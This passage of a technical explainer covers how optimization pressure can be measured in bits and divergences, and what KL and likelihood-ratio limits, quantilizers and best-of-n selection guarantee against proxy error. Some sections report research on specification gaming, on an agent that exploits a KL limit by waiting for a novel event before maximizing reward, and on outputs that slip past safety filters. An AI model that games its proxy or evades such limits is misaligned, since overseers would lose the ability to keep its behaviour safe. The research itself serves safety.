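$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{1/64} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{63/64} \approx 4.54 - 0.46 = 4.1\ \text{bits}$$

The true divergence between the answers is at least this large, and larger if training also changed which wrong answers the model gives.

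### How many draws is one answer worth?

A simpler approach is to count how many samples from the base model it takes to match one answer from the trained model. Researchers can calculate this with pass@k, an existing measure of the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. If the base model solves a problem 2% of the time and the trained model solves it 60% of the time, we need the k for which 1 − 0.98ᵏ = 0.6. That is about 45 draws, so the training is worth 5.5 selection bits on this problem. The calculation assumes a perfect checker picks out the correct sample; an imperfect one would need more draws.

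*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The comparison covered mathematics, programming and visual problems, and models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both got tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

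Both models get k attempts where the curves cross, so the crossing point doesn't show how many base-model draws match one answer from the trained model. Another comparison in the same paper gives an upper bound on that number. Across six training algorithms, the base model's pass@256 exceeded the trained model's pass@1 by more than 40 percentage points. The base model therefore needed fewer than 256 draws to match the trained model's average score, so the training is worth less than 8 bits by this measure.

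Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made models find correct solutions more efficiently but gave them no new ways of reasoning. To check whether the base model had reached correct answers by luck, they read its solutions to the hardest solvable school-level problems. For 24 of the 25 problems it solved, at least one solution was properly reasoned. They also found that, on two competition problems, the base model predicts the trained model's reasoning about as well, per token, as it predicts the more predictable of its own texts. This evidence is less convincing because small per-token differences add up over a long text. A difference of 0.01 bits per token comes to 10 bits over 1,000 tokens.

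Miłosz and colleagues found something similar in chess. They improved a network that plays without search by having it play against itself. The puzzles it newly solved were ones where the original network had ranked the winning move second or third. It solved no new puzzles where the original network gave the winning move less than about a 5% chance. Raising a move's probability from 5% to 100% multiplies it by 20, which is 4.3 bits.

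*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning with a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base. Sampling can't fully settle this dispute. If a base model fails a problem 1,024 times, we can be 95% confident that its chance of success is below 0.29%. If the trained model succeeds half the time, one of its answers is then worth at least 237 draws from the base model, or 7.9 bits, but the results set no upper limit on how many draws it could be worth.

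Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained to imitate the reasoning of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. It clearly outperformed its own base model at every k they tried. Imitation may add a great many bits when measured from that base, but it would add roughly none when measured from DeepSeek-R1, which produced the original reasoning.

### Choosing a zero point

The choice of baseline therefore determines which part of the optimization we count. Suppose a chess position has 32 legal moves and a program's search settles on one of them with certainty. The probabilities below are invented, and the spread would differ in other positions.

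| Baseline | Question it answers | Probability of the move | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | How far is the choice from blind chance? | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| The network before self-play training | How much did later training and search change the choice? | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| The deployed network without search | What did the search add to this move? | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| A model of human players | How unusual is the move for a person? | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |

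Random outputs are almost useless as a baseline for a language model. With 100,000 possible tokens, any 100-token reply that the model is certain to give diverges from random by 1,661 bits, whether it is a proof or a nursery rhyme. The pretrained model, before its developers trained it to be helpful or to reason, is a better baseline for measuring what later training and search add, but it leaves out whatever pretraining contributed. The deployed model without extra sampling suits an operator who wants to know how much optimization drawing 64 samples adds over drawing one, but this baseline changes with every release.

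A human baseline needs a model of what people do. Monroe and colleagues built Maia-3, a chess model that takes the players' ratings as an input and correctly predicts 57.1% of moves in online games. The score depends on which people we choose as the baseline, since a move that beginners almost never find may be routine for masters. A program could also play far better than any human and still score close to zero on most moves, because the best move is often one that people would play too. Pretrained language models are already a rough human baseline for writing, because they learned largely from text that people wrote.

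## What does a limit on bits or divergence guarantee?

A cap on the number of candidates limits how often a rare harmful output reaches the user, since best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely. If one draw is harmful with probability p, the ceiling is the chance that at least one of the n draws is harmful:

$$P(\text{harmful output}) \le 1-(1-p)^n \le np$$

If each sample from the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the chance of selecting a harmful output from n = 1,000 independent samples is at most just under 0.1%. This limit holds for any proxy score used to make the selection, so it can be applied without knowing where the score is wrong.

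To use this ceiling, the operator has to know p, and showing with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million takes about three million draws without a single harmful one. p also depends on the situation, since a model that almost never writes malware when asked about mortgages may write it quite often when asked for malware. The ceiling is of little use once n approaches 1/p. If p is one in a thousand, best-of-1,000 can return a harmful output up to 63% of the time.

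A safety filter lowers p, but the number of draws must include the candidates it rejects. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that discard candidates a learned filter rejects, and defines "safety hacking" as returning an output that passes the filter but is unsafe. If the filter misses one harmful output in a hundred, a harm that occurs once in a million draws gets through once in 100 million, and the ceiling for 1,000 draws falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. But an operator might keep drawing until 1,000 candidates have passed. If the filter passes only one candidate in a hundred, this takes about 100,000 draws, which raises the ceiling back to 0.1%.

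### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built this kind of limit into an agent called a quantilizer. It ranks the base policy's actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1%. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), suggests using human behaviour as the base distribution. The agent would then act roughly as a person might on an unusually good day, as judged by the proxy score.

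Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the short proof that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Actions in the top fraction have their probability divided by q, and the others drop to zero. (An action that straddles the threshold gets a smaller increase.) Now let c(a) be a cost that the proxy score ignores, which can be zero but never negative. With D for the base distribution and Q for the quantilizer's:

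$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

If the base policy's plans cause $50 of unnoticed damage on average, a 0.01-quantilizer's plans cause at most $5,000 on average. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which plans do the damage.

Best-of-n satisfies the same inequality with 1/q replaced by n, because its likelihood ratio never exceeds n. The quantilizer achieves a higher average score under the same bound, because it applies the full factor to every action in the top fraction. With normally distributed scores, a 1/16-quantilizer averages 1.97 standard deviations above the base policy, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16. Taylor showed that no policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected score. Two policies with the same protection against rare harms can have quite different KL divergences, here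 4 bits for the quantilizer and 2.65 bits for best-of-16.

The guarantee depends heavily on the hidden cost never being negative. Carey splits the designer's true reward into the explicit score and an implicit part that the score leaves out. The proof still works if the implicit part has a known upper limit, though the guarantee is weaker. Without an upper limit, the proof fails completely. For example, if half of the base policy's actions have a hidden loss of a million dollars and the other half have a hidden gain of a million, the average hidden cost is zero. But if the losing half scores higher, a 0.5-quantilizer loses a million dollars every time.

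Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each, an agent trained to maximize the proxy score got a high score by doing something useless or forbidden, such as trapping the pinball between two bumpers. The quantilizers avoided the worst of this behavior and beat that agent on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, they did clearly better on the hopping task and somewhat worse on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution the theorem describes.

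The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the more basic objection that the factor 1/q applies to good and bad outputs alike. If a brilliant chemistry result and a catastrophe each have a base probability of one in a million, a 0.001-quantilizer can't raise either above one in a thousand. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base policy by about as much as it is more capable. A commenter replied that quantilizers should be compared with systems that have no safe base distribution, and that the statistical trade-off probably matters less than whether the base distribution is safe. The reply seems right about what quantilizers are for, but it shifts most of the safety problem to the choice of base policy.

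### What a KL limit allows

Developers who train models with reinforcement learning usually penalize KL divergence instead of limiting the largest likelihood ratio. To see what a KL limit guarantees, we can sort all outputs into harmful and harmless. Merging outputs can't increase a divergence, so if the base policy is harmful with probability p and the new policy with probability s, a limit of D nats requires

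$$s\ln\frac{s}{p} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-p} \;\le\; D$$

The largest s that satisfies this is the worst case. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) solves the same equation to find the worst transition probability within a given divergence of an estimate. The worst case is achievable here too, by a policy that produces the harmful output with probability s and otherwise behaves exactly like the base policy.

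Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of at most 5.91 nats. If we know only that a policy's divergence is within that limit, a harm with a one-in-a-million probability under the base policy can have a probability of 48% under the new one. The table makes the same comparison for smaller numbers of candidates.

| Candidates, n | Ceiling from the number of draws | KL bound for best-of-n | Ceiling from a KL limit of that size |
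|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0004% | 0.64 nats | 6.3% |
| 16 | 0.0016% | 1.84 nats | 17% |
| 64 | 0.0064% | 3.17 nats | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.91 nats | 48% |

The KL limit allows so much harm because the divergence is an average of logarithms. Raising the probability of harm from one in a million to 48% multiplies it by about 480,000, but the natural logarithm of that factor is only 13.1, and it has a weight of 48% in the average. Guaranteeing that the probability stays at or below 0.1% through KL alone would require a limit of 0.0059 nats. That would rule out almost any selection, since even best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.19 nats when there are no ties.

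Most policies with a divergence of 5.91 nats, including best-of-1,000, are far from this worst case, but an auditor who sees only the divergence can't tell which policy produced it. OpenAI's researchers typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality fell. At 10 nats, a harm that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy can have a probability of up to 76%, and at 13.8 nats it can reach 100%.

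Other divergences give ceilings in between. A limit on the Rényi divergence of order 2 restricts the average likelihood ratio instead of its average logarithm. An event's new probability is at most the square root of the product of p and that average ratio. For best-of-1,000 the average ratio is about 500, which gives a ceiling of 2.2%. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) recommends Rényi limits because a KL penalty need not grow in proportion to a policy's shift toward rare, extreme outputs.

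A limit on total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, gives a much weaker guarantee than a limit on KL divergence. A total variation limit of 0.1 lets a policy produce a particular disaster 10% of the time even if the base policy never would. A finite KL divergence from the base policy rules this out, because the policy can then produce only outputs that the base policy could also produce.

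### Long tasks

All of these ceilings weaken when a system selects at every step of a task. As with answers built in blocks, best-of-n selection can multiply the probability of each step by up to n, and so the probability of a T-step sequence by up to nᵀ. If a harmful six-step sequence has a base probability of one in a million and the system runs best-of-10 at every step, the ceiling on its probability is 10⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 1, which guarantees nothing. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

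The loss is smaller if the harm takes only one step, such as deleting a database. Suppose the base policy deletes the database with probability at most one in a million at each step, whatever happened before. Then best-of-10 at each of 100 steps deletes it with probability at most 100 × 10 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.1%. Requiring that limit to hold after any earlier steps is a strong condition, because earlier selection can lead the system into situations where deleting the database is a common next step, for example by filling the disk.

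An operator could instead fix the total factor and divide it equally among the steps. To stay within a total factor of 1,000 over 100 steps, each step can multiply probabilities by at most 1.07. Even best-of-2 can multiply them by up to 2, so the operator could use it on only nine of the 100 steps.

Selecting among complete attempts avoids the problem. If the system runs the whole task 1,000 times in a simulator and then carries out the best attempt, the factor is 1,000 however long the task is. This requires a good simulator, or a task where every failed attempt can be undone. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* applies quantilization to the choice of a policy for the whole process. It replaces the unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy, so this isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. The result covers only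 processes with a finite number of states, which leaves out most of what a language model does.

### When the base policy is an imitation

So far p has been the base policy's probability of harm. People who trust a base policy often do so because it imitates people, and they are thinking of the probability that a person would cause the harm. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that these two probabilities can be very different, and that a capable agent can exploit the difference.

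A good imitator can't be certain about situations it has never seen. An imitator might average over many hypotheses about how people behave, giving simpler ones more weight. One hypothesis is that people will carry on as before. Another is that they will do so until some event that has never happened, and will then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. The two make identical predictions until the event occurs, so past data can't distinguish them. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight.

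An agent can then wait for the event and follow the second hypothesis exactly. The imitator assigned that behaviour about a millionth of its total weight, so the agent's divergence from the imitator is at most about 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. This divergence occurs only once, at the switch, and the agent can then pursue its reward indefinitely without adding to it.

The theorem by Cohen and colleagues makes this precise for an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis. The divergence needed for nearly maximal reward depends on the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the event and one further number, plus a constant. It does not depend on how long the agent acts afterwards. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

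The argument also affects the np bound, although the paper is about KL. If people would never do something and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million, best-of-1,000 can do it once in a thousand runs. An operator who took p from the human record would have expected it never to happen. An agent can also be close to the imitator without being close to people. Suppose people never take some action and the imitator takes it one time in a thousand. People's divergence from the imitator can then be only 0.001 nats, but an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from people.

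To test part of this, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher in a text conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the agent's reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. The agent's architecture prevented it from exceeding a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned the agent half the maximum reward.

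With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. The agent used much of this budget in the first few turns, because once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less reliably. Ten nats corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student's worries with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

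Longer conversations did not weaken the effect. With the total budget held fixed, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats, even though the divergence per token fell. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor total divergence over an episode instead of divergence per token.

The experiment supports the claim that a small divergence can produce a lasting change in simple behaviour. It doesn't test the most alarming step, which is that reward-maximizing plans are simple enough to require only a small divergence. Silence is easy to describe for reasons unrelated to the reward, but a plan to take control of one's own reward might take far more than 20 bits. Cohen and colleagues say that this step remains unverified and that their ideal imitator is unrealistic.

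Their proposed remedy keeps the KL limit but replaces the base policy with a "pessimistic" imitator. This imitator has a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person would, so a KL limit measured from the imitator also holds when measured from the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model.

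### Measuring visited states

A harmful policy can also stay close to the base policy at every step and still reach very different states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) show this in *Correlated Proxies* with simulated diabetes patients. The proxy score penalized the cost of insulin, so the trained policy gave slightly less of it each time. Each dose looked ordinary, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Comparing only the policies' actions would reveal little of the large difference in the states they visit.

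Their main theorem therefore limits the distribution of visited states and actions. It uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the average likelihood ratio under the new policy minus 1. Let r be the correlation between the proxy score and true quality under the base policy, and measure both in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

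The part of the proxy score unrelated to true quality could have contributed at most the square root to the gain. If the proxy gain is larger, true quality must have risen.

The theorem applies to best-of-n when the system gives a single answer, because the distribution over states and actions is then just the distribution of answers. With normally distributed scores and no ties, best-of-16 gains 1.77 standard deviations on the proxy and has a chi-squared divergence of 7.26. The theorem then guarantees an improvement in true quality if its correlation with the proxy is above 0.76. More selection requires a higher correlation, from 0.42 for best-of-4 to 0.99 for best-of-1,000. True quality may well improve at lower correlations too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

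Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no limit on actions alone can give this kind of guarantee for tasks with many steps. In the diabetes simulation, where scores are negative and higher is better, the base policy's true reward was about −73,000. Training without a limit lowered it to −599,000. A chi-squared limit on actions gave −75,000, slightly worse than the base policy, and the same limit on visited states and actions gave −48,000. A policy trained directly on the true reward reached −43,000.

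For a chatbot that gives one answer, states and actions coincide, so only the choice of divergence matters. The base policy's true reward was 16.4. A KL limit raised it to 16.8 and a chi-squared limit to 16.9, a small difference given how much the KL results varied between runs. The researchers also used the true reward to find the best setting of each limit, which produced these figures, but a developer would not normally have the true reward. In practice, a second neural network must estimate how far the visited states have shifted, and the theorem does not cover errors in that estimate.

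### How much proxy error can a limit allow?

Both the quantilizer's guarantee and the chi-squared bound need information about costs or correlations under the base policy. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a bound that needs only the range of the proxy's errors. The error for an output is its proxy score minus its true quality. If every error lies within an interval of width M, moving from the base policy to a new one changes the average error by at most

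$$M\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{2}}$$

If a quantity's values span a range of width M, its average under the optimized policy differs from its average under the base policy by at most M times the total variation distance between the two policies. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence in nats.

Suppose a reward model rates answers on a ten-point scale and is never more than one point too high or too low, so M = 2. At the divergence of best-of-2, the average rating can be inflated by at most 0.62 points more than under the base policy. At the divergence of best-of-16, the bound is 1.92 points, close to the maximum of 2 that holds with no limit at all, so the bound is informative only for quite mild selection. If we know that a system uses best-of-16, we can use its total variation of 0.78 directly, which gives a slightly better bound of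 1.56 points.

It also doesn't show which of two policies is safer. Wahi demonstrates this with three outputs, each with a probability of 1/3 under the base policy. All three are worthless, but the proxy score gives the second 1 point and the others 0. Class A contains the base policy and a policy with probabilities 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Class B contains the base policy and one with probabilities of about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27.

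| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest KL divergence from the base policy | 0.280 nats | 0.013 nats |
| Largest average error in the class | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Class A moves about twenty times as far from the base policy as Class B by KL divergence, yet its worst error is smaller. Its second policy moves probability away from the overrated output, so the largest error in the class is the one the base policy already had. Class B makes a tiny move in the wrong direction. The square-root bound holds in both cases, but it only limits how much error a move of a given size could cause, and a policy that moves further may do no harm.

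A mistake in the proxy score does the most damage at small divergences when it affects common outputs. In another of Wahi's examples, the base policy gives a worthless answer half the time and the proxy rates that answer highest. Average true quality under the base policy is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-2 returns the worthless answer 75% of the time, and average true quality falls to 0.18. A limit that permits even one extra candidate would not have prevented this. The np bound doesn't help either, because with n = 2 and p = 0.5 it equals 1.

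Wahi also warns against limits that only resemble a KL limit, such as a cap on how many words a developer may change when rewriting a system's instructions to improve it. Such a cap is easy to enforce, but it doesn't limit how much the model's behaviour changes, because one new sentence can change the behaviour completely and a page of additions may change it very little. The square-root bound therefore applies only if someone measures the outputs.

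### How many bits would a safe objective take?

A limit on selection would matter less if designers could write down an objective that was safe to maximize without restraint. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information such an objective would need. The bits in this result measure how much information the designer gives the system about the true objective, not how hard the system searches.

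They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, and compare two ways an AI system can be ignorant. A robot that acts at random probably falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A highly capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The researchers call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the values of these two outcomes.

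Call the threshold v. Let ε be the average value of maximizing the best objective chosen without any information, plus half a standard deviation, and let a be the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome. To stay above the threshold, an unrestrained maximizer needs an objective that carries at least

$$\frac{1}{a}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{\varepsilon} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-\varepsilon}\right]\ \text{bits}$$

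about the true one. The bracket is the two-outcome KL divergence again, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become harder to find. The factor 1/a is there because naming one acceptable outcome isn't enough. If the agent can bring about any given outcome only one time in a million, the designer has to supply a list of about a million alternatives.

With v = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and a = 0.000001, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is much less than the data developers already use to train reward models. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For a coding agent that manages an electricity grid, they suggest that describing one outcome in full might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. Their argument here is informal. With v = 0.5, the bracket reaches a trillion bits only if ε is about 2 to the power of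 minus two trillion, and the paper includes no measurement of ε for any real system.

The theorem also assumes that outcomes have independent values, so learning that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict the value of the next. Real reward models do generalize, though imperfectly. A second theorem lets the designer sort outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, but the groups must still be independent of one another. The factor 1/a then depends on the most attainable group. If the agent could nearly always reach some broad group, such as all outcomes in which the grid keeps running as it does today, the factor would be close to 1 and the requirement would be far smaller. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping wouldn't help much, but only for the special case where every outcome in a group is attainable in exactly the same situations.

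The remaining theorem concerns limited optimization. The agent starts from the policies that are best when nothing is known about the environment or the true objective. It then maximizes λ times its proxy reward minus the KL divergence from that starting point, so a larger λ means more optimization pressure. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy reward and some positive λ for which the agent does better on average than the uninformed policies. The only condition is that those policies sometimes differ in true value.

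This gives a formal reason to expect that limited optimization can be worth having when unlimited optimization would be catastrophic. But it is an existence result, so it doesn't show how to find the proxy reward or the right λ, and the improvement could be minute. It also measures divergence from an uninformed policy, whereas developers measure it from a trained model that already contains a great deal of information about the world. An operator who sampled at most sixteen candidates from a language model couldn't tell from the theorem whether sixteen was too many.

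## What happens to true quality as selection gets stronger?

As a system selects harder on a proxy score, true quality usually rises at first, and in many experiments it later falls. Measuring this with human judges is expensive, because they would have to rate thousands of outputs at every level of selection. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against the small models' ratings and scored the results with the gold model.

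### Two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, in nats. The average gold score, measured from its level under the base policy, followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β come from fitting each curve to the data, and they differ between the two methods. Roughly, α is how fast quality rises at first, and β is how strongly further optimization counteracts that gain.

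The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. Because the divergence is d², the whole gain is lost when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. The table shows this for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, with gold scores in standard deviations.

| Candidates, n | KL divergence by the formula | d | Gain in gold score |
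|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 nats | 2.00 | 1.00 (the peak) |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 nats | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, best-of-16 achieves 90% of the available gain in true quality, and quality falls slowly past the peak as the number of candidates grows, so an operator who samples somewhat too few or too many candidates loses little quality.

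Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted their later results up to n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near zero, where its slope is infinite. Both curves changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the researchers could predict the peak height for other sizes. A larger language model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

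These curves are averages over many questions, and single questions can behave differently. For example, when given the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the system returned "A sponge" with 10 candidates (gold score 0.48), a description of a tornado with 100 to 1,000 candidates (−0.34), and a description of a pothole with 30,000 (0.55).

The gold model is also only a substitute for human raters. If people rate responses highly for being impressive even when they aren't helpful, their ratings diverge from what they want, and this experiment leaves out that second source of error.

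### Equal divergence, unequal effect

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain in true quality, and also to produce the same decline. At a divergence where best-of-n is past its peak, a policy trained by reinforcement learning may therefore still be improving. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing how much two different methods optimize, although it gives regular curves within one method.

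They offer two reasons. A policy can change in ways that add divergence without affecting any reward model score, for example by preferring one synonym to another. Conversely, a very small but well-chosen change can alter behaviour a great deal. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against the divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

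Penalizing KL divergence during training raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given divergence, but it didn't measurably raise the gold score. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why the gain follows a square root

Mroueh's limit on the average proxy score also applies to true quality: if quality is normally distributed under the base policy with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats can raise its average by at most σ√(2K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof. It starts from a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under the base policy. Let f be t times the amount by which an output's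 quality exceeds the mean, for any positive number t. For a normal distribution the logarithm is then t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2K).

Two nats can therefore raise quality by at most two standard deviations, and a gain of four standard deviations takes at least eight nats. Each further standard deviation takes more nats than the last because the normal density falls off faster and faster, in proportion to e^(−x²/2) at x standard deviations from the mean. If the proxy score were perfect, the best achievable gain would be a straight line in d with slope √2, which makes d a natural horizontal axis.

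The bound only ever rises with K, so it explains why the gain slows down, not why it reverses.

### How much the training data can support

A reward model can rank answers only as well as its training data allow. Suppose that developers train it on M comparisons between pairs of answers. In the model analysed by Aouad and colleagues, the gain then satisfies

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

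where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant. The data give no reason to prefer any of the remaining answers to an average one. The best possible selector therefore does about as well as someone who picks the best of 2pM normal draws, whose expected maximum grows as the square root of the logarithm of their number. A larger divergence doesn't help once the data are exhausted.

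Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and proxy scores that come within a constant factor of this bound. The gain grows as the square root of the smaller of K and log M. Doubling the comparisons raises the useful divergence by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, about as much as doubling the candidates adds in best-of-n. On this theory, an operator should increase the number of candidates roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

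To test the dependence on M, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score across all numbers of candidates.

A curve of the form a + b√(ln M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks at every proxy size. The figure was about 95% to 96% when the researchers added random noise that changed about a third of the preference labels. Curves proportional to √M or to M fitted much worse, at 80% and 57% for the smallest proxy. For that proxy, ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M), with 99.0% against 99.2%. The two are hard to distinguish there because √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range. Tests on the larger proxies favoured √(ln M).

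The researchers found each peak using the gold model, which a developer would not normally have. The theory also doesn't explain why quality falls past the peak. In the theory, an answer's proxy score is its expected quality given the comparisons, so selecting harder on that score never lowers expected quality. For quality to fall, the proxy must overrate some of the answers it scores highest.

### Errors that only slow the gain

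In the simplest model, the proxy score is true quality plus a random error independent of quality. Selecting for a high score then selects for both high quality and high error. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the share of the gain in proxy score that comes from higher quality equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances.

When quality and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of the gain in proxy score is a real gain in quality, so selecting harder never lowers quality. Best-of-16, for example, raises the proxy score by 1.77 of its own standard deviations. That equals 2.50 standard deviations of quality, and quality rises by 1.25 of those.

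Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error can't produce their falling curves. They attribute the fall mainly to reward models scoring unusual answers wrongly. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

### How the tail of the error decides the outcome

The effect of very strong selection depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how probable very large errors are. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are correct. A correct answer is worth 1 point and an incorrect one 0, and the proxy score is this value plus a random error. If the winning answer scores 5, it is either a correct answer with an error of 4 or an incorrect one with an error of 5. The odds that it is correct are the initial odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by how many times more probable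 an error of 4 is than an error of 5.

| Distribution of the error | Chance correct at a score of 2 | At a score of 5 | At a score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 53% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 43% | 35% | 23% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for correct answers and 2 for incorrect ones | 33% | 0.4% | Nearly 0% |

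Drawing more candidates raises the winning score, which moves the system to the right in this table. If errors are normal, their probability falls more and more steeply as they grow, so a higher score is stronger evidence of a correct answer. If errors are Laplace, each extra point reduces their probability by the same factor, so the evidence stops getting stronger. Student's t is heavy-tailed, so an error of 20 is almost as probable as one of 19. An extreme score is then almost no evidence, and the chance of a correct answer returns to the original 20%.

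*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version of these results for best-of-n, assuming that true quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it. As n grows, average true quality approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, levels off above the base policy's average if they are Laplace, and returns to that average if they are heavy-tailed. In the paper's simulations, quality fell within 512 candidates when the tails were very heavy. When the tails were only slightly heavier than a normal distribution's, quality was still rising at 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall.

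The assumption of independence does not hold in the last row of the table. Incorrect answers there have more variable scores than correct ones, so nearly all the extreme scores belong to incorrect answers, and strong selection does worse than choosing at random. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by comparing the upper tails of the scores for correct and incorrect answers.

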